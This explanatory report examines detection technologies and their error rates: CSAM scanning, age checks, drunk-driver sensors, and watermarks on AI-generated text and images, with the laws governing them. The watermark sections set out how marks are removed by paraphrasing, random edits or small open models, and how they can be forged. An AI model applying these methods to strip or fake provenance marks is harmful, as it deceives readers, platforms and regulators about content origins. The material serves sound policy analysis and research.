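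Hash matching can still lead to mistaken reports. A database may contain a picture that doesn't belong there, or one that is illegal in one country and legal in another. Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports in 2024 from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such material, and judged 48% of them irrelevant under German criminal law. That figure is not the error rate of any one technology, because the reports include both hash matches and classifier flags, from both public posts and private messages.

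False matches can also be created deliberately. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check pictures against a database before uploading them. Apple would act only after about 30 matches, and it estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at under one in a trillion a year. Within weeks, researchers had made harmless pictures whose fingerprints matched those of other images. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such spoofing. It quietly shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

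### Britain's accreditation route

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the British communications regulator, order a platform to scan for child abuse material in public posts and private messages, and for terrorism content in public posts. Such an order, called a technology notice, can require a particular tool only if Ofcom or a body it appoints has accredited the tool against minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State approves those standards on Ofcom's advice. For child abuse material, Ofcom can instead require a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets them. The Act therefore requires evidence of a tool's accuracy before a company can be made to use it, as Congress did for baggage scanners in 1990.

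The strength of that safeguard depends on the standards. Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), part of its advice to the government in May, has four principles: technical performance, fairness between groups of people, robustness and maintainability. Each principle has several objectives, and each objective has a set of questions. An assessor gives five points for robust and comprehensive evidence, one for evidence with notable limitations, and none if the evidence is missing or misleading. To pass, a tool needs 80% of the points for its performance metrics, 40% for every other objective and 60% for each principle. It also needs 60% overall, but any tool that reaches 60% for each principle will meet this requirement, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principle scores.

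The 40% mark is low for something as important as the tool's resistance to attacks and circumvention. If five questions covered it, a developer could answer two fully, leave three blank and still pass with 10 of 25 points, provided that better answers elsewhere raised the robustness score to 60%. The performance metrics are stricter. With five questions, a developer could pass with one weak answer (84%) but not with two (68%).

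All these points are awarded for good evidence, whatever error rate it shows. The draft sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. A careful developer whose tool wrongly flagged one innocent picture in 1,000 could in principle score as well as one whose tool wrongly flagged one in a million, if the assessor accepted that both tools suited the settings they were designed for. The FAA, by contrast, required baggage scanners to reach fixed figures in a test run by its own staff.

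Ofcom considered a common test for detection tools. Britain's National Crime Agency recommended using the same data for every tool, with real abuse images and a stated proportion of harmless ones, but asked who could lawfully supply and store such a collection. Ofcom replied in *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026) that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run the tests honestly. That is a fair reason to distrust developers' results, but it applies equally to the evidence Ofcom will now accept. Independent testing would remove the problem. Ofcom decided not to require it for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026).

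The social network X wanted evaluators to measure the tools' performance on X itself. Ofcom replied that it does not yet know which service will use a tool when it accredits it, and that it will consider compatibility, privacy and security before issuing a notice. It gave the same reply to campaigners who wanted a human rights assessment during accreditation. A tool could therefore be accredited without anyone knowing how accurate it would be on a particular messaging service.

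The government published the final text on 4 September as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA means child sexual exploitation and abuse. Martin reports that Ofcom had announced no accredited tool by 16 November, so it could not yet order any company to use one. That day Ofcom finalised separate rules requiring large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse images, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images.

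The limit to public content reduces the harm from false positives, because reviewers who check wrongly flagged posts are not reading private messages. Supporters of scanning on users' devices respond that it is the only way to find material that abusers exchange through end-to-end encrypted services, since the companies running those services cannot read the messages. Ofcom concluded that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices, but left open what a technology notice might later require.

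### Europe's error reports

EU law permits companies to scan private messages but does not require it. In December 2020, privacy rules written for telephone operators began to cover messaging apps and webmail, and Facebook stopped scanning its European users' messages. Over the next 18 weeks, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 58% fewer reports concerning the EU. This drop is the best evidence defenders of scanning have that it finds cases nobody else would report, although a report may not lead to a rescued child or a conviction.

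In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption from those rules. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* explains that it applied to messaging, webmail and internet telephony. Companies that used the exemption had to limit errors as far as possible and publish a yearly report on the cases they found, users' complaints and the outcomes, and the number and ratio of false positives for each technology. They didn't have to estimate how much abuse material they missed, so even perfect reports would not have revealed a detection rate.

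When the Commission reviewed the companies' reports in December 2023, it found that they contained different kinds of data in different formats. Some companies measured errors by counting the accounts they had restored after appeals, which leaves out wrongly flagged users who did not appeal. National governments' figures on victims and convictions were also incomplete. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient for a definitive judgement on whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was not. With data this poor, it could have found no such indication even if the error rate had been high.

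The Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law would have let authorities order companies to scan messages. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, the Council, which represents national governments, left these orders out of its 2025 position, while the Commission and the Parliament still wanted them. The three institutions began negotiating on 9 December 2025.

The temporary exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026. In March the European Parliament backed extending it to August 2027, except for end-to-end encrypted messages and data about who contacts whom, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Talks with the Council failed, and on 26 March the Parliament rejected the Commission's longer extension by 311 votes to 228. The exemption lapsed, and the Council did not approve a replacement until 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary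 detection*. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection* gives 2028 as the end date of the new rules, which took effect while the institutions were still negotiating the permanent law.

### What "highly effective" age checks must do

Britain did not require accreditation for age checks. Since 2025 pornography sites have had to use checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, as have social media services that allow pornography or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom's guidance gives four criteria: technical accuracy in laboratory tests, robustness in real conditions, reliability (reproducible results from trustworthy evidence) and fairness (avoiding bias between groups). Ofcom lists seven methods that can qualify, including photo ID, credit cards, bank records and facial age estimation, and excludes asking users to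 state their age. It does not specify what share of children a check may let through or what share of adults it may turn away.

The gap matters most for facial age estimation, the method websites offer most often. NIST, which independently tests developers' algorithms, reported in 2024 that the average error on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, and that errors were nearly always larger for women's faces. If errors of that size follow a bell curve, a 17-year-old has about a 40% chance of being estimated as 18 or older. Halving the average error would reduce that chance only to about 30%, because the two ages are just a year apart.

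Websites can let fewer minors through by setting a "challenge age" above the legal one. If everyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way, the same 17-year-old has about a 2% chance of passing on looks alone, but about 78% of 22-year-olds face a second check. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) found that some services had not followed the regulator's guidance on challenge ages.

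Australia's age limit of 16 was harder to enforce because many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or credit card. A government-commissioned technology trial concluded in August 2025 that age checks could be private and effective but that no single method suited every situation. In early results, facial estimation placed school pupils within 18 months of their true age 85% of the time. According to the final report, facial estimation wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds. Australia has roughly 300,000 people in each year of age, so at that rate about 25,000 16-year-olds would need another way to prove they were old enough.

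Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to keep them from having accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which is the government's best evidence that the law had an effect. But one child may hold several accounts, and the total does not show how many belonged to people 16 or older or how many children kept theirs.

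### Circumvention and wrongful blocking

Ofcom reviewed 32 services, which completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain all now check ages. Ofcom also reports that among children whom a website had asked to prove their age, the share asked to do more than state it rose from 25% in July 2025 to 43% in January 2026. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that the share of children using popular services who had been asked to prove their age at all rose from 41% before the same change in the law to 51% after it. If the two surveys describe the same group, the share of children asked to do more than state their age rose from about 10% to about 22%.

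Only 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check, though 16% thought they could. Ofcom judges that circumvention "appears low" but warns that survey answers may understate it. Miah and Littlewood (2026) note in *Online Safety* that use of virtual private networks rose in the six months after the checks began. Adults use these networks too, so the increase does not measure evasion by children.

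Almost half of the pornography services that children visited had no age checks, and some of these sites gained visitors as traffic to compliant ones fell sharply. Ofcom's evidence suggests that checks deter many children who encounter them, so better enforcement against the remaining sites might protect more children than better face estimation would. Ofcom also has serious doubts about social media systems that infer age from a user's activity, which may have missed large numbers of children.

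Wrongful blocking is harder to measure. On average, 57.8% of people who completed a check on the services in the study appeared to be over 18 or over the challenge age. Some of the other 42% were children whom the check correctly stopped, and others were adults who may have passed on a second attempt. Figures on successful appeals could help separate the two groups, but only six services supplied them, and many offered no appeal process.

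The government will soon rely on these systems for younger users. Kendall (2026), in *June progress statement*, announced that Britain would also ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s. The government expects the restrictions to begin in spring 2027 and asked Ofcom to report by October on which checks are effective at 16. Some checks on Ofcom's list for 18 won't work at that age. A credit card, for example, can show that someone is an adult but can't distinguish a 16-year-old from a 15-year-old.

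### The cost of errors in cars

The US statute on impaired drivers requires detection technology to be accurate. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, the regulator, NHTSA, must also show that it can test for accuracy, and a manufacturer must be able to know with certainty whether a car will pass. NHTSA has therefore built a prototype device that simulates an impaired person's breath, so that it can test every sensor with the same input. It is considering a similar device for touch sensors. Cameras that check a driver's eyes or steering for signs of impairment would need different tests, and most of those now on sale check for drowsiness or inattention.

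The 2021 law allows a car's sensors to detect either alcohol or impairment. NHTSA's January 2024 advance notice lists distinguishing between kinds of impairment as an unsolved problem. Stopping a sober driver who is falling asleep would be an error for a camera meant to detect alcohol, but arguably a success for one meant to detect impairment. NHTSA therefore can't set an error rate until it decides what the sensor is supposed to detect.

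If drivers made a billion trips a day, a sensor that was right 99.9% of the time would make a million mistakes a day, or 365 million a year. Americans make about 620 million trips a day, so it would make about 620,000 daily mistakes. A sober person who drove twice a day would be wrongly stopped by the sensor about once every 16 months. Cutting that to once in 20 years would require a false positive rate of about one in 15,000. The stops would probably fall unevenly, because someone who often drives drunk friends home might set off a breath sensor repeatedly.

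Overall accuracy is as misleading a target for drunk-driver sensors as it is for polygraph screening, because a sensor that never stopped anyone would be right on 99.94% of trips. NHTSA needs separate limits on how often a sensor stops sober drivers and how often it misses drunk ones, and has settled on neither. It knows of no technology that claims to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

Defenders of the mandate point to the lives it could save. The law cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that such technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year. At 99.9% accuracy, there would be about 24,000 wrongful stops for each life saved; at one false positive in 15,000 trips, there would be about 1,600. Many people might accept the second figure, and perhaps even the first, if a stop meant a minute's delay and another attempt, but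 fewer would if it left them stranded. The estimate assumes that every car has a working sensor, so the full benefit would take many years to arrive.

Ignition interlocks, which make a driver blow into a tube before the engine starts, provide the best practical evidence. NHTSA considers them proven to prevent drunk driving among people with previous convictions. But those drivers are much more likely to drive drunk than the general public, and they take a deliberate test, whereas the sensors in new cars must work passively. The *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026), by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), stresses that the car sensors are for prevention and not law enforcement, and opposes giving the police or government access to the data. That answers a privacy objection but doesn't address the risk of a sensor wrongly preventing a sober driver from starting the car.

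NHTSA first explained the missed deadline to Congress in December 2024, and wrote in February 2026 that the findings had not changed materially. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if the Secretary of Transportation determines that no standard can yet meet the Safety Act. The Insurance Institute plans to add features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, to the criteria for its top safety award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding them to its own car ratings. Either step could bring sensors into ordinary traffic, where researchers could count their errors before the government required the sensors.

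## Watermarks and their removal, 2022–2026

A watermark detector, unlike a drunk-driver sensor, looks for a signal that was deliberately added. The company that generates a text or picture hides the signal in the content, so it can remain after platforms discard the signed metadata. How long it lasts depends on how the company makes the mark and what people do to the content afterwards.

### Favoured words

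In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, and Hendrik Kirchner devised an early way to watermark a language model's text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that many later studies have tested.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from its vocabulary according to the probabilities it assigns. Before each draw, the watermarking software feeds the previous token into a formula that splits the vocabulary at random into a "green list" of favoured tokens and a "red list" of the rest. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model draws them more often. The split changes with every token, so readers don't see the same words repeated.

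A detector that has the formula can rebuild each list and count the favoured tokens without access to the model. Someone who writes without knowing the lists should use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures any surplus with a statistic called z:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of favoured tokens, and γ is the share of favoured tokens expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over that expectation, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a random fluctuation.

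Suppose a text has 200 tokens and the formula favours half the vocabulary each time (γ = 0.5). Without a watermark, the text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it has 130, its z-score is about 4.2, which is above a detection threshold of 4. If somebody rewords the text and 112 favoured tokens remain, the z-score falls to about 1.7. About one human-written text in 22 would score at least that high, so a threshold low enough to flag the reworded text would also flag many innocent writers.

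The scheme works well on unedited text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had a model write about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, which contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Light editing does little damage. In a stricter version, where the model uses only favoured tokens, an attacker who knew every list and changed 200 tokens out of 1,000 would still leave a z-score of 6.3. Each change can remove two favoured tokens, because it also alters the list for the next token, but removing the watermark still requires changing roughly a quarter of the text, which a thorough paraphrase easily does.

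### False flags at scale

At a z threshold of 4, the detector would wrongly flag about three human-written texts in 100,000. A company that checked a billion texts would wrongly flag some 30,000. If 1% of the billion carried the mark and the detector caught 98.4% of those, 99.7% of its flags would be correct, a far better predictive value than any polygraph screening programme could reach. But the people behind the 30,000 false flags would face accusations that the statistic made look convincing. Raising the threshold to 6 would cut false flags to about one in a billion. The detector would still easily catch the average marked text in the test, which had a z of 8.4, but it would miss more of the short or edited ones.

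These calculations assume that human writers use favoured tokens at random, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be on the favoured list after "Barack", an article that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 favoured tokens from a single chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

The calculations also cover only one company's watermark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that providers still have no common standard. If 100 companies each ran their own detector with an error rate of three in 100,000, about 0.3% of human-written texts, or three million in a billion, would trigger at least one of them.

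### Google's tournament

Google was the first company to watermark a chatbot's text on a large scale. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See et al., 2024) describes its system, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token by a knockout tournament. For each round, the software uses a secret key and the previous four tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a new random-looking 0 or 1. In a three-round tournament, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher number advances, with ties broken at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token. Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments.

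The detector uses the key to recalculate the numbers for each token of a text and averages them. An unmarked text should average about 0.5, and a marked one should score higher.

A one-round example shows how this can leave the model's style unchanged. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" equal probability. If the key gives "big" a 1 and "large" a 0, "big" wins 75% of the time, losing only when both candidates are "large". If the numbers are reversed, "big" wins 25% of the time. Across many keys and contexts, the two words still appear equally often, but the chosen word's number averages 0.625 instead of 0.5. If the model gave "big" a 99% probability, both candidates would nearly always be the same word and the average would be only 0.505.

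Predictable text therefore carries little watermark signal. There are few sensible ways to finish a standard line of code, and a question about a date has one right answer. Most of the marked texts that the detector missed in the 2023 test were also predictable, typically passages that the model had memorised. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) found that the open-source version of SynthID-Text was barely better than chance at recognising marked code.

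Text watermarks might also become harder to detect even when no one tries to remove them. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to predict the next word with more certainty, which leaves fewer opportunities to embed a watermark. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

Before Google adopted SynthID-Text, it ran a live test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses. It randomly sent equal numbers of queries to watermarked and unwatermarked versions of the model, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could be due to chance. This is good evidence that users did not find the watermarked responses worse, but the test did not measure how often a detector recognised them. Google's published detection tests used smaller, openly available models and allowed a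 false positive rate of 1%, more than 300 times the rate in the 2023 scheme. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had published error rates for a text watermark in public use.

### Pictures, sound and video

An image has far more room for a hidden signal than a paragraph of text. Older methods make tiny changes to the image's pixels or to its frequencies, the components that describe its coarse and fine detail. Newer methods train one neural network to hide a string of bits and another to read it, or build the mark into the image generator. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise that the generator starts from, while Stable Signature adjusts the generator's last stage so that every image it produces carries the same signature.

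A detector usually recovers a string of bits and compares it with the expected one. With 100 bits, an unmarked picture should match about 50 by chance, and only about one in 3.5 million would match 75 or more. The bits that real detectors recover don't behave exactly like coin tosses, so careful testers set the threshold by running the detector on thousands of unmarked pictures.

The string can also identify the model version or the user's account. Text watermarks can carry this kind of information too, though the published version of SynthID-Text does not. A watermark that identifies an account raises the same privacy problem as a signed record.

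Audio watermarks typically hide faint patterns beneath louder sounds. Video watermarks can repeat a signal across many frames, so that some of it survives cutting or compression. Audio watermarks have the longest record of failure, dating back to 2000, when Felten's group defeated all four of the music industry's candidates.

### Watermarks in the sand

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions about what attackers can do. A watermark is strong in this sense if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably degrading the content. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits.

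Removing a watermark through small random changes requires a way to judge whether an altered version is as good an answer as the original. The changes must preserve quality often enough, and a long series of them must be able to lead from any good answer to any other in a reasonable time.

An attacker can remove a watermark from an essay by making small random changes, one at a time, and keeping only versions that are still good. Eventually the result no longer depends on which essay the attacker started from, so it is no more likely to carry the watermark than an essay written by someone who didn't use the scheme. If the watermark has a low false positive rate, that likelihood is small, because nearly all the good essays people might write have to count as unmarked. A lower false positive rate therefore makes removal more certain. The attacker doesn't need the secret key or even the name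 of the scheme.

The theorem requires the new essay to be as good as the old one but not to have the same meaning. That is enough for a student who only wants the same grade, but not for a forger who needs to keep a particular false claim or face. The theorem also doesn't show that repeated random edits remove a watermark quickly enough to be worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method is inefficient, but they expect better AI to help attackers more than defenders, since attackers can use it both to make edits and to judge the results. If a question has only one good answer, the attack has no other answers to move to, but there is also no room for a watermark.

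The removal method was tested on three text watermarks. For the favoured-word scheme, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below even a lenient detection threshold, and GPT-4 judged the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals. The method also greatly weakened two image watermarks.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers can, in practice, move a watermarked text far from the original and reliably judge whether its quality has held up. The researchers altered watermarked texts up to 1,000 times. In all 4,555 tests, AI models could still identify which of two starting texts the result had come from, so the texts had not moved far. The best automatic judge of quality was only 77% accurate when compared with human judgments. The attacks removed 26% of the watermarks, but only about 10% after excluding texts that human readers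 rejected as damaged.

These results make the theorem a less reliable guide to what an attacker can do in a few hours. They don't show that watermarks are durable, since a text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and later models are likely to be better judges.

Zhang and colleagues accept that weak watermarks are useful against people who make little effort to remove them. Such marks can help developers keep AI text out of training data and make cheating on assignments less convenient. Most people who paste a chatbot's answer into an email have no reason to disguise it. A marking law meant to help readers recognise ordinary AI content could therefore succeed even if a determined fraudster can remove the mark, but a marking law meant to prevent fraud could not.

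### How often removal succeeds

Attackers can have another AI model rewrite the whole text at once. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* tried this with a small, freely available model. *Vaporizer* (2026) compared several automatic methods, including paraphrasing and word swaps. *VOW* (2026) proposed a new watermark and tested it against rewriting by two OpenAI models.

For images, the best evidence comes from a challenge at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that asked teams to remove hidden watermarks from 300 pictures in each of two tracks. In one track, teams knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about it. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entries.

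| Test | Attacker's knowledge of the mark | Marks removed | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaporizer*, SynthID-Text | None needed | 14% with the best method | Word swaps and deletions did little harm but removed few marks |
| *VOW*, its own text mark | None needed | Over 90% | Meaning largely kept |
| *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, three text marks | None needed | 98–100% of those detected beforehand | Meaning largely kept |
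| Shamshad and colleagues, images | Method known, settings secret | 96.3% | Little visible change |
| Shamshad and colleagues, images | None | 95.7% | Little visible change |

The 14% removal rate is misleadingly low. *Vaporizer* counted a SynthID-Text mark as removed only if the text's score fell below 0.5. Since unmarked text averages about 0.5, roughly half of human-written texts would have counted as marked by this test.

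The 98–100% removal rates come from a test on texts of only 50 tokens. If half the vocabulary is favoured, a 50-token text needs 40 favoured tokens (80%) to reach a z-score of 4, while a 200-token text needs 129 (65%). Short texts therefore have few favoured tokens to spare, and the detectors had already missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing. The 100% removal rate for the favoured-word scheme is based on 100 paraphrases of only nine texts.

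A watermark weakened by paraphrasing can still be detected if the text is long enough. In the worked example, 56% of the tokens were still on the favoured lists after rewording, which gave a z of 1.7 for 200 tokens. If the same share survived in a text of more than about 1,100 tokens, z would exceed 4. This might help a publisher that checks novels, but it does little for a platform that checks social media posts.

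A larger 2025 experiment called WaterPark, which *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* summarises, tested ten text schemes. The detection rate for SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and to 23.2% after translation. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought the rate for every scheme below 30%. Detection also varied with the model that wrote the text. After one attack, the detector caught 85.8% of favoured-word marks in text from one model and 33.4% in text from another. *VOW* likewise found no scheme that it could reliably detect after paraphrasing. The evidence is fairly strong that text marks often survive light edits but seldom survive a full rewrite by a capable model.

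The image results are harder to attribute to one team's skill. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding et al., 2025), written by the competition's organisers, reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the watermarks from at least 89% of the pictures on average while keeping high visual quality. The organisers counted a picture as still marked if it passed a threshold that would wrongly flag one unmarked picture in 1,000. Among the winners' pictures, about 11 of 300 still passed in the track where they knew the watermarking method, and about 13 of 300 in the track where they did not. The tracks used different pictures, so the comparison is inexact, but keeping the method secret seems to have protected the marks very little.

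Removal took some effort. The winners spent up to two hours training one of their tools on one graphics processor, and they needed extra steps to restore colour and contrast. For one mark, the restored pictures had a structural similarity of 0.82 to the marked originals, where 1 means identical. A casual viewer would probably not notice the difference, but a photographer might. In the track with known methods, the marks were variants of two published academic designs. A company's private mark could perform better or worse, and there are no published error rates for outsiders to check.

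### Forged marks

A forger may instead want the detector to flag text that the company's model never wrote. Such spoofing could discredit a genuine document or make a company appear responsible for racist text. The false positive rate of three in 100,000 doesn't protect against spoofing, because it applies to writers who don't know the favoured lists and aren't trying to match them.

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that Pang and colleagues identified a conflict between resisting removal and resisting forgery. A mark that survives editing also survives edits that change the meaning. In a marked text of 200 tokens with 159.5 favoured ones, the average in the 2023 test, someone could insert a libel by replacing 30 tokens without knowing the lists. The text would still have about 142 favoured tokens, and z would still be about 5.9. A fragile mark would vanish after such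 a change, which would protect the company's reputation but weaken detection.

Other forgers need no original text to alter. *PASA* (2026), which proposes its own text watermark, cites research suggesting that an adversary can train a model to produce text that detectors accept as marked. It also cites attempts to strengthen watermarks against both forgery and removal at once. Removing a watermark leaves readers unwarned, but a forged one can be used to accuse someone, and a court or employer that treats watermarks as proof may never consider that it was forged.

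### Models that anyone can run

SynthID-Text and the favoured-word scheme are applied as the model generates text, by software that runs alongside it. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without that software. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on such models once people run them on their own machines.

Developers can instead try to build the watermark into the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Souverain (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, describes several ways to do this. A developer can train a new model on the output of a marked one, reward a model during training for producing detectable text, or add small secret changes to the weights afterwards. Souverain recommends more research on these methods because they may better withstand later changes to the model, but finds that no existing approach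 meets all the requirements of European law. A user who has the weights can keep training the model, so a built-in mark needs to survive changes that its designer can't foresee.

People can also use open models to remove watermarks from closed models' text. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, a model with only 1.5 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, removed nearly every detected mark. A law that requires large AI companies to watermark their output can cover text that customers copy unchanged, but it can't stop a customer from running the text through a small unmarked model at home.

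### Who may use the detector

A company that watermarks its content must decide who can check for the watermark. If it publishes the formula that generates its lists of favoured words, anyone can test a text and researchers can measure the error rates. But attackers can also see which words carry the watermark, and either replace them to remove it or use them to forge watermarked text.

If the company keeps the formula secret, outsiders have to trust its answers. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that can reveal from a model's responses whether it carries a common kind of mark, and applies them to three models in public use. Such tests can expose a company that has marked its text without admitting it, but they can't show how often its detector is wrong or where it has set the threshold. The threshold matters a great deal for texts with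 weak signals. When *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* moved the threshold of its open SynthID-Text detector by 10%, 93.6% of the verdicts changed. At the original threshold, the detector had flagged 10 of 184 reworded human texts (5.4%). A writer wrongly flagged by a secret detector could appeal only to the company that ran it.

One compromise is a website that returns a verdict without revealing the formula. Limits on its use, like those California now allows, may not stop forgers from testing altered versions. The teams in the image challenge removed nearly all the marks even though they could check their results only five times a day. The same limits would stop researchers from verifying a low false positive rate. Under the rule PCAST applied to fingerprints, showing that a detector wrongly flags fewer than three in 100,000 human-written texts requires testing about 100,000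 of them without a single flag.

Some cryptographic schemes let anyone verify a watermark with a public key but allow only the company to create one, which makes it harder to forge a mark from scratch. *VOW* ties the detector to a key the company committed to in advance, so users can check that the company used that key. Neither design prevents a paraphrase from removing the mark, and an attacker can use a public test to check whether the paraphrase has worked.

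Nemecek and colleagues suggest another possibility, giving detailed scores to accredited outsiders and limited or no access to the public. Researchers could then run the 100,000 texts without giving every forger the same access. The arrangement's value would depend on who did the accrediting, since a company that chose its own examiners could pick those least likely to report poor results.

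## Marking AI content becomes a legal duty, 2023 to June 2026

Some AI companies promised to mark their output before any law required it. In July 2023 seven of them, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and nine more followed over the next year. The companies promised "robust" watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and pictures, and tools for checking whether their own systems had made a given file. The commitments did not cover text, define "robust" or address how often the tools might be wrong. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already released, and only if they launched after the company had developed its marking system, with no deadline for doing so.

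Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. Marking had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92%, compared with 53% overall. Companies with no sound or picture models automatically received full marks, which raised the average. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, with Apple at zero. The researchers gave points for documenting a marking system and a checking tool, but did not test either one. Google, Meta and Microsoft all scored 100%, yet The Washington Post found in October 2025 that platforms they own were discarding the records.

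### Four undefined criteria in the AI Act

The European Union made marking a legal duty in its 2024 AI Act. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide systems that generate audio, images, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The article also takes into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". It exempts tools that only assist standard editing or leave the substance of the user's material unchanged. The duty was to begin on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

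A state-of-the-art clause can make a duty stricter without new legislation. Congress never updated the copy-protection rule for video recorders, but a company that relies on a 2024 watermark in 2030 could be in breach of Article 50 if better watermarks have become standard. Enforcing the clause requires knowing what the state of the art is. No company had published error rates for a text watermark in public use, so a regulator who accused one of falling short would first have to establish how well other companies' watermarks performed.

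Souverain tried in 2025 to make the four criteria measurable. Existing tests cover whether a detector finds a text watermark, whether the mark survives changes, and whether it makes the writing worse. Researchers had hardly considered interoperability, which is roughly whether one company's detector can work with another's marks, so Souverain proposed ways to assess it. Souverain also points out that choosing between false positives and missed marks is partly a moral decision. A university that fears accusing honest students would set a stricter threshold than a platform trying to remove spam. The Act requires marks to be "reliable" without specifying which error matters more, so the company that runs the detector decides. Unmeasured criteria also invite the "symbolic compliance" that *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* criticised in 2026.

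### California's tool and hidden disclosure

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), which the governor signed that September, is more specific about what companies must build. It applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. For images, video and sound recordings, but not text, providers of these systems must offer a free public tool that lets anyone check whether their system created or altered the content. They must also put a hidden disclosure in such content giving the company's name, the system and version, the time, and a unique identifier.

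The provider's own tool must be able to detect the disclosure, with no exception for technical feasibility. California is therefore stricter than the EU for files that nobody has altered. But California's law sets no limit on false positives, so a tool that sometimes flagged genuine photographs could still comply. Its only provision on the tool's performance requires providers to collect user feedback and consider it when they try to improve the tool. Such feedback is more likely to reveal false alarms than fakes that the tool missed.

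The disclosure must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible." The winners of the 2024 image challenge removed about 96% of the marks after training one of their tools for up to two hours. A court might not call that extraordinarily difficult, but a company could argue that nothing better was feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is a small sum for the largest AI companies and far below the maximum fine in the EU.

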